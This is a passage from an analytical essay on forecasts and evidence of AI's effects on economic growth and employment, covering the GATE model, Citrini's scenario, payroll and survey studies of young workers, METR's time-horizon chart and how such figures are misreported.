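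Several other assumptions push growth up. Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE lets AI do any task given enough compute, including physical work that would need robots. In the model, nothing delays adoption, and a single planner with perfect foresight makes all investment decisions. The model also leaves out technological progress outside AI, which pushes growth down. Letting AI speed up research in general would often make output rise to infinity in a finite time, which the model can't handle.

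GATE's near-term predictions are poor. It calculated that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, when OpenAI's Stargate project planned to invest $500 billion. It also predicted growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. They added three optional assumptions, that AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, that investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and that displaced people don't move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive near full automation.

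Potlogea and Ho conclude that nobody should confidently rule out explosive growth, and they take the investment result as some evidence that the world is spending too little on AI. The first conclusion is reasonable, because the basic mechanism survives many changes to the model. The second is weaker. The model implies that investors should be spending about 50 times as much as they are, but the more likely explanation for that gap is that the model omits something investors know about, such as how long it takes to put AI to use. Epoch itself recommends treating the results as a description of possible dynamics, not as precise predictions.

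### Citrini's scenario of mass unemployment

GATE assumes that someone will always want the extra output. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (February 2026), by the investment research firm Citrini Research, imagines a future in which demand falls short. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak.

In the story, AI becomes good enough that companies lay off many office workers. According to Fortune (2026), Citrini says white-collar workers hold half of US jobs and account for about three quarters of discretionary spending, so their lost income hurts other businesses. Those businesses cut costs by automating more, which causes further layoffs. Displaced professionals take gig work, which pushes down wages for that work. Eventually people can't pay their mortgages, and the crisis reaches the banks.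 The Online Citizen's *Citrini Research warns of 2028 economic collapse driven by artificial intelligence* (2026) explains the memo's term "Ghost GDP" as output that keeps growing in the statistics while the economy people live in shrinks.

Citrini gives numbers but no equations connecting them. Unemployment of 10.2% is about six points above its recent level. If all the newly unemployed were office workers, about one in eight office workers would have lost their job. Even if they stopped all discretionary spending, the national total would fall by only about 9%. Whether this becomes a spiral depends on how many further job losses each round causes. If every 100 layoffs lead to 50 more, those to 25, and so on, total layoffs are twice the first round. If every 100 lead to 90 more, the total is ten times the first round, and if they lead to 100 or more, the losses never stop by themselves.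 The scenario depends on a high rate of further layoffs, but Citrini doesn't estimate that rate.

The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal by its strategist Frank Flight, which Fortune describes as using real-time economic data. Such data can show that no crisis had begun by February 2026, but can't rule one out by 2028. A more basic objection comes from the definition of GDP. Output that businesses sell is also somebody's spending, and the money businesses save on wages becomes profits, lower prices or investment. If consumers buy much less while GDP grows, companies, governments or foreigners must be buying more. This could still be terrible for people without jobs, but a collapse in total demand becomes harder to explain. The government and the Federal Reserve would also probably respond by cutting taxes or interest rates, or increasing benefits.

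Another common objection is that earlier technologies eventually created new kinds of work. Citrini answers in the memo that AI also keeps improving at the tasks displaced workers would move to. That is a serious reason to doubt the historical comparison, but it supports lasting job losses better than it supports such a rapid crash. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave a median forecast of 6% unemployment in 2050, even if AI progresses rapidly.

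Citrini also described its memo as "a scenario, not a prediction", meant to prepare readers for unlikely but severe risks, so it would be unfair to criticise the 10.2% figure as a forecast. The memo therefore gives investors no probability for the scenario, though Allwork.Space's *10% Unemployment by 2028* (2026) reports that the memo unsettled global markets.

### Why job losses are hard to forecast

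Lee warns that if researchers don't produce better forecasts of AI's effect on labour, sensational ones will fill the gap. Better forecasts are hard to produce partly because a forecaster who knew exactly what AI could do in 2030 would still have to predict its adoption, including how companies would reorganise work around it.

Adoption in turn depends on wages, which are part of what economists are trying to forecast. If a task costs a company $20 when a person does it and $15 when AI does, the company will automate it. But if many companies do the same and wages fall by 30%, the person costs $14 and the next company has no reason to switch. Acemoglu's formula omits this effect because it uses a fixed share of tasks worth automating. The same effect should slow Citrini's spiral, since falling wages make automation less worthwhile.

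Relationships found in past data can also stop holding. Economists usually use historical data to estimate how employment responds to a technology, but data on chatbots that help people write may be of little use for predicting the effects of agents that do whole projects. Lee notes that standard models for forecasting the whole economy work well in stable conditions but less well when the economy's structure changes. Models that describe workers looking for jobs and firms hiring them can represent such changes, but their results can depend heavily on their assumptions. Averages also cause errors, because two firms can employ people in the same occupation and use the same AI, yet one cuts staff while the other takes on more work.

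Some researchers simulate workers with language models to try to avoid relying only on historical data. One project that Lee cites simulated 8.4 million people in New York City and compared their overall behaviour with census and labour statistics. The method can represent conditions that have never occurred, but the simulated workers may reflect how the language model portrays people rather than how people would actually behave.

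Researchers may need years to recognise a good forecast, because employment effects develop slowly and agencies keep revising their figures. Lee proposes public competitions in which teams forecast employment, wages and AI adoption from the same data and are ranked by a scoring rule such as the Brier score. Forecasts of adoption would be especially useful, because researchers could check them long before the effects on employment were clear.

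## What employment data show so far

Economists now have more than three years of employment records since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The records show who had a job and what it paid, but not how many people would have had jobs without AI. Economists have to estimate that number, and they disagree about AI's effect on jobs partly because their methods differ.

### Comparing more and less exposed jobs

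Simply comparing people who use AI with people who don't can be badly misleading. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* that Danish workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to, but the gap was just as large before chatbots existed.

Economists therefore usually compare changes over time, a method called difference-in-differences. They rank occupations by exposure and calculate

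estimated effect = change in more exposed jobs − change in less exposed jobs

If employment falls by 3% in the more exposed jobs and rises by 2% in the others, the estimate is −5 percentage points. A recession that lowers employment by the same percentage in both groups doesn't change the estimate.

This difference is AI's effect only if employment in the two groups would have changed equally without AI, and if AI had no effect on the less exposed jobs. The exposure scores must also pick out the right jobs, although raters often disagree on the scores. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without AI, so they check whether employment in the two groups moved together before 2022.

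The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly office jobs, and several other things happened to office jobs around the time ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before the release. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. A US tax change in 2022 stopped companies from immediately deducting the cost of research, including software development. Remote work also made it easier to move jobs abroad. Any of these could produce a gap between more and less exposed jobs even if AI had no effect.

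### The 19% gap among young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the best-known study of this kind, used records from the payroll company ADP. It followed a fixed set of firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into fifths by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores.

They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. Even if AI caused the whole two-point shortfall, that would come to only about 0.4% of all jobs in the sample.

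Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

A gap of 19% doesn't mean that 19% of the jobs disappeared. Very different changes produce the same figure:

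| Change in exposed jobs | Change in less exposed jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| −19% | 0% | 19% |
| −11% (actual) | +10% (actual) | 19% |
| −10% | +11% | 19% |
| 0% | +23% | 19% |

Workers who move from more exposed jobs to less exposed ones also widen the gap, because they lower employment in one group and raise it in the other. In November 2022, 57 of every 100 young workers in the sample had jobs in the two most exposed fifths. If four of those 57 had taken less exposed jobs instead, employment would be 7% lower in the exposed group and 9% higher in the other, a gap of 15%, with nobody out of work. Young people's total employment in the sample fell by only 1.9%, so such moves may account for some of the gap. Moving could still hurt these workers if their new jobs are worse.

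The gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, since the rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell in both groups. Kaymak (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. Unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people there are taking longer to find new jobs rather than because they are leaving or losing jobs faster.

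By the ADP study's current measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later. Earlier versions of the study reported gaps of 13% and then 16%, but those figures were adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so comparing them with the 19% makes the rise look faster than it was. Brynjolfsson and colleagues switched to the simpler measure because it needs no modelling choices. They also acknowledge that the firm-adjusted estimates were more sensitive to changes in how they processed the data.

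### Testing the rival explanations

To test for other causes, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using firms they could follow back to 2018, and then adjusted for other differences between the occupations. The table shows how far young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell behind that in the least exposed fifth.

| Adjusted for | Gap at ages 22 to 25 |
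|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Economists at Google had blamed the gap on interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Adjusting for interest rates made almost no difference, but this is a weak test. It uses estimates from before 2020 that mostly reflect how rates affect goods-producing industries, so it may miss their effect on office hiring. The gap kept widening after rates had levelled off and begun to fall, which is better evidence against this explanation.

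Leaving out computer occupations barely changed the gap, and leaving out technology firms made it only slightly smaller, which suggests that neither the tax change nor a slump in technology hiring was the main cause. Offshoring doesn't easily explain the whole gap either, because the gap also appears among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Remote work may still matter, because Lambert and Schindler, using online career profiles and job advertisements, found that accounting for it greatly weakened the link between exposure and employment.

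The end of the pandemic boom is harder to dismiss as an explanation. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs had risen 13 points relative to the least exposed. It was back to its earlier relative level by November 2022 and then fell about 17 points further. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped at the earlier level. That isn't certain, since a firm that hired too many people and has few resignations may hire very few juniors for a while. But this explanation becomes less plausible the longer the decline lasts, and it has now lasted more than three years.

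Education is the most serious problem for the AI explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and the remaining nine points are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Among firms followed only since 2021, the adjustment cuts the gap from 19 points to six. Education and AI exposure are hard to separate because exposed jobs tend to need degrees. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, graduates make up at most 35% of workers in any one occupation.

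The adjustment could be removing part of AI's effect, since chatbots are good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach. Or something else may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the unadjusted gap overstates AI's effect. Evidence from occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees supports the AI explanation. Young people's employment still fell in the most exposed of these occupations and grew in the least exposed.

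The strongest evidence that AI has reduced young people's employment comes from how people use it. Using Anthropic's records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those in which they mostly use it for help. A one-standard-deviation increase in handing tasks over went with an 8 to 10 point drop in employment at ages 22 to 25. The drop was smaller in each older group up to the early thirties and close to zero after 40. Using Claude for help had no clear link with young people's employment. Interest rates wouldn't obviously produce this pattern, but offshoring might, because tasks that people can hand over completely to Claude may also be easy to send abroad.

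### Whether national data agree

The ADP customers in the study are larger than the average American employer, and jobs with high AI exposure are overrepresented among them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data and 2 points in the survey, where the confidence interval ran from a 5.5-point decline to a 1.1-point rise. Sampling error in the survey can't explain the difference.

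The two sources agree about professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. They disagree about education, health care and public administration, where young people's employment in exposed jobs did 7 points worse than in the least exposed jobs according to ADP and 25 points better according to the survey. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which may explain part of the disagreement. Without the weights, the overall gap in the survey is 5 points. The evidence of a large decline in office industries is good, but the data do not support applying the 19% figure to the whole country.

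The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, studies the whole workforce. In October 2026 it found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The lab also tracks the mix of occupations. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, which covers an earlier edition of the lab's analysis, explains that large-scale automation by AI should reduce the share of people working in the jobs at greatest risk. The lab found that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

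This is good evidence against mass displacement, but the method could easily miss the decline among young workers in ADP's records. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and the fall in their AI-exposed jobs reduced the group's employment by about 6%. That is less than 0.6% of all jobs, which would hardly change the national mix of occupations.

Small samples cause a similar problem for studies of graduates. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. It found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one didn't change this result.

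If such a survey reached 1,000 recent graduates each summer and 7% were unemployed, the rate would have to rise by about three points, to 10%, for researchers to have a good chance of detecting the change. The unemployment rate also doesn't capture graduates who settle for worse jobs. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper that compares college majors, found that the most exposed new graduates' initial employment fell by five percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. Both results could be right, since a graduate who takes a job in a shop instead of an office is employed but earns less.

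Massenkoff and McCrory used their observed exposure scores to compare unemployment in more and less exposed jobs. The difference was small and not statistically significant, according to Digital Applied (2026), a business guide. Massenkoff and McCrory also found that the rate at which workers aged 22 to 25 found jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by 14%, but this result was only marginally significant. It is consistent with the ADP study's finding about hiring, but is weak evidence by itself.

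Dominski and Lee found much larger effects across the whole workforce. They compared the Current Population Survey for late 2022 and early 2023 with the same months two years later. Lund and colleagues report that, in this study, each additional 10 points of exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. At that rate, employment in two occupations 30 points apart in exposure would have diverged by 17 to 26 percentage points in two years, among workers of all ages. The estimate is probably too high, because total employment in the most exposed fifth grew in ADP's records, although Dominski and Lee used their own exposure scores, so the scales may differ.

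Even where AI has reduced hiring, it is unlikely to be the only cause. In *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) examined why unemployed Americans have been finding jobs more slowly since mid-2023. The job-finding rate fell most steeply for people with stable work histories in occupations highly exposed to AI. But less exposed workers accounted for about half of the total decline, and AI does not explain their difficulties well.

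### Comparing Danish firms that did and didn't adopt chatbots

An exposed job may be at a firm that has never used AI, so Humlum and Vestergaard measured adoption directly. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks and teachers. They linked the answers to government records of monthly pay and hours up to December 2024.

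Earnings and hours changed about as much for chatbot users as for non-users, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day or said they saved over an hour a day. Users did become more likely to switch occupations, which shows that the method can detect an effect.

Young people's employment had also fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark. If chatbots were responsible, it should have fallen faster at workplaces that encouraged their use. Humlum and Vestergaard found no such difference. Early-career workers held about 8% of jobs, a share that had fallen by about 0.6 percentage points, and they ruled out an effect on that share of more than a third of a point. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, adoption could have caused at most 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points, of the fall. That is nearly a quarter of the fall,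 though the central estimate is close to zero.

The true upper limit may be higher, because workers in the comparison group also used chatbots. About 40% of workers had used them at work even where employers did nothing to promote them, and employers' initiatives nearly doubled that share. If encouragement raised the share from 40% to 80%, and the effect on young workers is proportional to the share using chatbots, the same confidence interval would allow chatbots to explain up to about 80% of the decline. That is an extreme case, but it shows that the study can rule out effects of employers' initiatives better than effects of chatbots in general.

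Firms may also cut hiring because they expect AI to do the work later. *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (Axios, January 2026) described an IT services firm that had paused its hiring plans while it considered using AI instead. In the Danish comparison, such a firm would count as a non-adopter, and the jobs it didn't fill would make employment at adopters look better. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this problem, but they found other evidence against large effects on non-adopters, including that 99.5% of workers who didn't use chatbots said AI hadn't affected their earnings. However, existing employees may not notice that their employer has stopped hiring juniors.

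### Layoff announcements, job advertisements and surveys

Counts of layoffs blamed on AI are weak evidence of its total effect on employment. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the reasons US employers give for job cuts. From January to September 2025, employers attributed 17,375 cuts to AI and 208,227 to economic conditions, according to AllMind's *AI isn't really moving the job market compared to bigger economic factors*, a summary of an Axios story. An employer may blame AI to make cost-cutting seem forward-looking, or blame the economy to avoid angering staff. Gizmodo's *AI is starting to show an impact in early career jobs* notes that critics have accused companies of using AI as a scapegoat.

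Even if employers reported honestly, layoff counts would be incomplete because they leave out jobs that firms never fill. The same article quotes an Irish government report that found employers had adjusted to AI mainly through hiring, as in the ADP study.

AI may be making job advertisements a less reliable measure of hiring, although they seem better suited to measuring it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them. The number of advertisements could therefore hold steady while hiring falls.

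Workers often don't know why they lost a job. In Jeffrey Dixon's survey of 1,250 US workers, about 3% reported losing one to AI. The same share of the whole US labour force would be some five million people, about three quarters of the number now unemployed. But 3% of the sample is only 37 or 38 people. If 2% of respondents had wrongly blamed AI, the true figure would be 1%, and researchers couldn't detect the error from the answers.

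Surveys of firms are more useful for learning what employers plan. Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Two thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, and firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. This is a forecast by people who make hiring decisions, but it doesn't show that AI has reduced employment so far. The French Treasury concluded in June that studies could not yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, partly because firms still made only modest use of AI.

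### How large an effect the studies could have missed

A finding of no significant effect is informative only if the study had enough statistical power, meaning a good enough chance of detecting an effect that exists. The usual standard is an 80% chance at the 5% significance level, which requires the true effect to be at least about 2.8 times the standard error, a measure of how much an estimate varies by chance. The last column below applies this rule to published standard errors, or to rough ones worked out from confidence intervals and significance levels.

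| Comparison | Estimate | Smallest effect it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, ages 22 to 25, unadjusted | −18 points | 10 points |
| Same, adjusted for education | −9 points | 15 points |
| Same ages in the American Community Survey, 2022–24 | −2 points | 5 points |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, chatbot users' earnings | About 0 | 3% |
| Same, early-career share of jobs | About 0 | 0.5 points (of about 8) |
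| Massenkoff and McCrory, young workers finding exposed jobs | −14% | At least 20% |

The second row shows why the dispute over education is so hard to settle. After the adjustment, researchers can't reliably detect an effect of nine points in the ADP data, so they can't distinguish a substantial effect of AI from none. For the Danish study, low power is a much smaller concern than the fact that its data end in December 2024. At that time, the best models could complete only software tasks that take people less than an hour, and few firms were using agents that do whole projects. The study's estimate of the effect of chatbots is precise, but it doesn't cover the effects of later systems.

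The exposure studies also can't measure an effect that all jobs share. If AI made every firm slightly more cautious about hiring, or raised spending and so created jobs everywhere, employment in more and less exposed jobs would change by similar amounts, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the change. AI could have reduced or increased total employment by a few tenths of a per cent without any of these studies detecting it. Displacement of several per cent of all workers would be much harder to miss.

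Better data could narrow the disagreement. ADP's records are recent and detailed, but they don't identify firms, so researchers can't tell which ones adopted AI. Researchers can link the Danish records to firms' AI adoption. Extending the Danish records to 2026, with a new survey of which firms use agents, would show whether young people's employment has now begun to fall faster at the firms that use AI most.

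## How charts and forecasts are used in public debate

Most people never read the papers behind these forecasts. They see a chart on social media or a sentence in a news story, which can easily leave out the success rate, the kind of task and the margin of error.

### METR's chart in the press and in policy

Some readers misinterpreted METR's chart of time horizons in its first year. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, complained that social media posts applied the results to tasks in general, although METR's paper made no such claim. By early 2026 METR's staff were objecting too. *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (Thompson, 2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx of METR told *MIT Technology Review* that people were "reading too much into the graph". It also lists myths about the chart, the first of which is that it measures AI's ability to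 take over all human jobs.

Coverage of METR's November update contains several such errors. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that AI can complete tasks that take an expert about a full working week. METR's figure was 27 hours, about two thirds of a 40-hour week, for checkable tasks at a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, the figure would probably be less than one working day. Faisal does report that the models did worse on work that requires judgement.

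Faisal and Newsroom America both wrote that METR's original chart showed task length doubling every four months. The figure in the original paper was seven months, and four is closer to METR's later estimate for models released since 2023. Task length grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four. The mistake also hid the speed-up, because METR's new figure of 3.6 months looks almost unchanged from four.

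Policymakers often see the chart in explainers and official reports. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox recommends it to any policymaker who has time to follow only one indicator, and describes it as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a review of research written for governments. Investors also have reason to watch it, since Fox notes that a sizable share of the world's capital is bet on automated coding.

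Fox explains the 50% success rate and the noise in the estimates, but the forecast dates seem wrong. Fox expects that, if the trend continues, AI will be able to do a week's work in 2028, a month's in 2029 and a year's in 2031. If the trend starts at 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every seven months, those dates are right only if a week has 168 hours, including nights and weekends. METR times people at work, so a week should be about 40 hours, which the same trend reaches in early 2027. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, used 40-hour weeks and forecast a week's work in 2027 and a month's in 2028.

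### Axes and error bars

People share METR's chart in two versions, one with a linear axis and one with a logarithmic axis. The table uses Timothy Lee's figures to show how high each model would appear on a chart 120 millimetres tall, if the logarithmic axis started at 30 seconds.

| Model | Time horizon | Height, linear axis | Height, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | 0.1 mm | 0 mm |
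| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 0.7 mm | 34 mm |
| o1 | 40 minutes | 7 mm | 72 mm |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours | 30 mm | 97 mm |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 120 mm | 120 mm |

On the linear axis, the last step makes up three quarters of the height, so AI seems to have taken off in early 2026. On the logarithmic axis, that step is smaller than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Both charts are accurate, but exponential growth on a linear axis always seems to have just taken off. A linear chart drawn in March 2023 would have shown GPT-4 at the top and GPT-3.5 at an eighth of that height.

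A linear axis also leaves little room for error bars. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end would be 66 centimetres above the baseline on the linear chart, but 28 millimetres above the model's point on the logarithmic one. Readers could see the interval on METR's website by hovering over the point, but a copied image might not include it. METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy". Joel Becker, also of METR, told Timothy Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

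*AI 2027* lost its uncertainty in a different way, because a story has to put each event in a particular month. Readers could easily take March 2027 as the authors' forecast for superhuman coding, even though Lifland's median was 2030. Naam calls the scenario an influential forecast, treats its time horizons as predictions and compares them with company records. The comparison is partly fair, since the authors also grade the story against what has happened, but it tests one possible course of events and not the authors' probabilities.

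### TechEquity's review of 28 job studies

Figures about jobs also reach policymakers without their caveats. Cohere (2026), an AI company, reports that the IMF, the OECD and US Senate proposals have cited Eloundou and colleagues' exposure figures. Those figures vary widely depending on the weight given to tasks for which AI would need added software.

TechEquity, an advocacy group focused on technology's effects on workers, reviewed 28 widely cited studies of AI and job loss in *White-Collar Bloodbath or AI-Washing?* (2026). Its public summary, *AI & Jobs*, counts 13 that find AI is causing or will cause significant displacement, 13 that find it unclear whether, when or how AI will displace jobs, and two that expect new jobs to offset any losses. More than half of the studies that found significant displacement used an AI model to judge which tasks AI could do. TechEquity concludes that the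 most rigorous studies are also the most uncertain, and that these "don't make headlines".

The review's sample gives little support to the claim that alarming studies get more attention in the news. TechEquity chose the 28 studies because news articles and opinion pieces cited them most, and as many of them were uncertain as alarming. To support the claim, the review would have to compare how often journalists cited each study.

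The claim that rigorous studies tend to be uncertain may be partly circular. TechEquity describes rigorous studies as those that use diverse methods and go beyond exposure scores, and it credits the uncertain group with "more cautious methods". If caution counts as rigour, rigorous studies will tend to be uncertain by definition.

The three categories also leave out an important kind of result, a finding of little effect. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study, for example, found fairly precisely that there was little effect up to 2024, so neither "unclear" nor "offset by new jobs" describes it. The first category also combines studies that measure job losses with studies that predict them. Tawil, in a policy paper for the Carnegie Endowment, instead sorts views by what people expect. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labour over roughly a decade, while the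 "patient" expect gradual change. A study that finds little effect so far is compatible with either view.

TechEquity's example from the displacement group is research that used Claude to analyse people's conversations with Claude. This sounds like Anthropic's work, such as the study by Massenkoff and McCrory, which found no significant difference in unemployment between more and less exposed jobs, and only "suggestive evidence" of slower hiring among the young. If TechEquity counted that study as finding significant displacement, it misclassified the study. The think tank Equitable Growth also notes that studies using exposure scores have found positive, negative and neutral effects on employment.

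TechEquity's overall caution still has independent support. A Brookings review calls the evidence on AI's present effects inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups of workers premature. But TechEquity is much less cautious in explaining layoffs. It states that many layoffs attributed to AI "had nothing to do with machines replacing workers", and that companies were correcting pandemic over-hiring or sending a signal to investors. Company filings can show that a firm hired too many people, but not that AI played no part in its decision to lay people off.

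### Amodei's forecast and Anthropic's own data

The best-known forecast of job losses came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. On 28 May, Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported his view that within one to five years AI could eliminate "half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to 10–20%. The wording is Axios's paraphrase of an interview, and it gives a period from May 2026 to May 2030 but no probability.

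A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, restates Amodei's forecast as the loss of half of white-collar jobs and 20% unemployment. It omits the dates, the lower end of the unemployment range and, most importantly, the word "entry-level". Suppose that half of US jobs are white-collar, as Citrini says, and that a fifth of those are entry-level. Amodei's forecast would mean losing 5% of all jobs, and the brief's version 25%. If nobody found other work, unemployment would rise from about 4% to 9% under Amodei's forecast, close to the bottom of his range, and to about 29% under the brief's version, well above the top of it.

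In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", at least not yet. Lichtenberg (2026) summarises the evidence in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why...*. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate. McCrory did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year.

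These statements don't strictly conflict, because McCrory was describing the present and Amodei's forecast period has more than three years left. If McCrory is also right about the year to July 2027, unemployment would have to rise by nearly six points in the remaining 34 months to reach 10%. Unemployment rose by five points in less than two years after December 2007, so a rise of that size is possible. But the early part of Amodei's range now looks wrong, and nobody can score the rest without a probability.

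Their explanations conflict more clearly. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". McCrory thinks it mostly makes skilled people more productive. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026) quotes McCrory's observation that people with more expertise succeed more often with Claude and recover better from its errors. This is good evidence that expertise still matters with present models. McCrory also points out that Claude doesn't handle all the tasks in any occupation, but that is weaker evidence, since an employer can cut staff long before AI does every task.

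Lichtenberg argues that if AI were replacing junior consultants, lawyers and analysts as fast as Amodei described, unemployment in exposed jobs should already be rising. That is a fair test of the pace, but unemployment figures miss graduates who settle for other work or stop looking. McCrory acknowledges that hiring of young workers in exposed jobs has softened, though AI's effect is hard to separate from other causes.

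Amodei's position has also changed. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and become ten times as productive. This is a version of the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper raises total use of it. Employment then stays level only if customers want ten times as much output. If they want five times as much, half the jobs disappear, so the same reasoning can support a forecast of stable employment or one of large job losses. In June he returned to the more pessimistic view, arguing that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

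### Forecasts that affect their own outcome

A forecast about AI can change what companies and governments do. Data & Society (2026), a research institute, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that AI's backers expect savings from replacing white-collar workers to repay their investment. A forecast that AI will replace office workers can therefore reassure investors even as it alarms the workers. Investors' money pays for more chips and research, which makes the forecast more likely to come true.

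Employers can also slow hiring before AI is ready. In May 2025 Axios described executives pausing job listings until they knew whether AI could do the work, and said its own managers had to explain why AI wouldn't do a job before they could fill it. If many firms do this, entry-level hiring will fall because of what employers expect, and the drop will show up as an effect of AI in studies that compare jobs exposed to AI with unexposed ones. Axios' *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people* (2025) warned that companies that bet wrongly would have started a "massive voluntary disruption" for nothing.

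Career choices respond more slowly. A US radiologist trains for about nine years after college, so if students had avoided radiology on Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice, hospitals would have fewer radiologists now, when demand is growing fast. The shortage would also have given hospitals more reason to buy AI, which might have made the advice look better than it was.

Some forecasters publish a forecast to help prevent the outcome it describes. Amodei told Axios that he was speaking out to get governments and other AI companies to prepare, and he suggested a tax of perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) recommends that governments build the capacity to detect disruption early and interpret it. If Amodei's warning led governments to adopt policies like these, and the policies prevented mass unemployment, his forecast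 would look wrong. Forecasters can reduce this confusion by publishing separate forecasts for what happens if governments respond and if they don't.

A forecaster's honesty is hard to infer from who benefits from the forecast. Alarming forecasts make an AI company's products sound capable, and Axios noted that Amodei gave the warning after a day on stage promoting Anthropic's products. But he also proposed a tax that would cost the company money. Calm forecasts can help AI companies too, by weakening the case for such taxes. TechEquity argues that describing AI as unstoppable suits employers who want to cut jobs, but TechEquity campaigns for workers, and its own message that "the future is up to us" suits that campaign. These interests are good reasons to check each claim, but they aren't evidence that it is false.

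### Whether to publish uncertain forecasts

Amodei argues for publishing forecasts because AI companies have a duty to be honest about what they expect, and because workers are a little better off if someone warns them. To people who call this hype, Amodei replies, "Well, what if they're right?" Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of job losses does not excuse failing to help workers today. Publishing forecasts also lets outsiders find mistakes, as titotal did with the *AI 2027* model.

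The argument against publishing such numbers is that readers may give them more weight than they deserve. Witkin worries that even experts accept flawed research if it "provides a sheen of rigor to a widely accepted narrative". The response to the METR chart supports part of this concern, since many people ignored caveats that were available from the start.

The harm from a wrong forecast depends on the decisions people base on it. Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference when their new job pays less, so it costs little if few people lose their jobs. Persuading students to abandon an occupation does them a lot of harm if the forecast is wrong, and they can't easily reverse the choice. Uncertain forecasts are therefore worth publishing, with probabilities and dates, but they are a much better basis for policies like wage insurance than for steering students away from an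 occupation.

### Checking a chart

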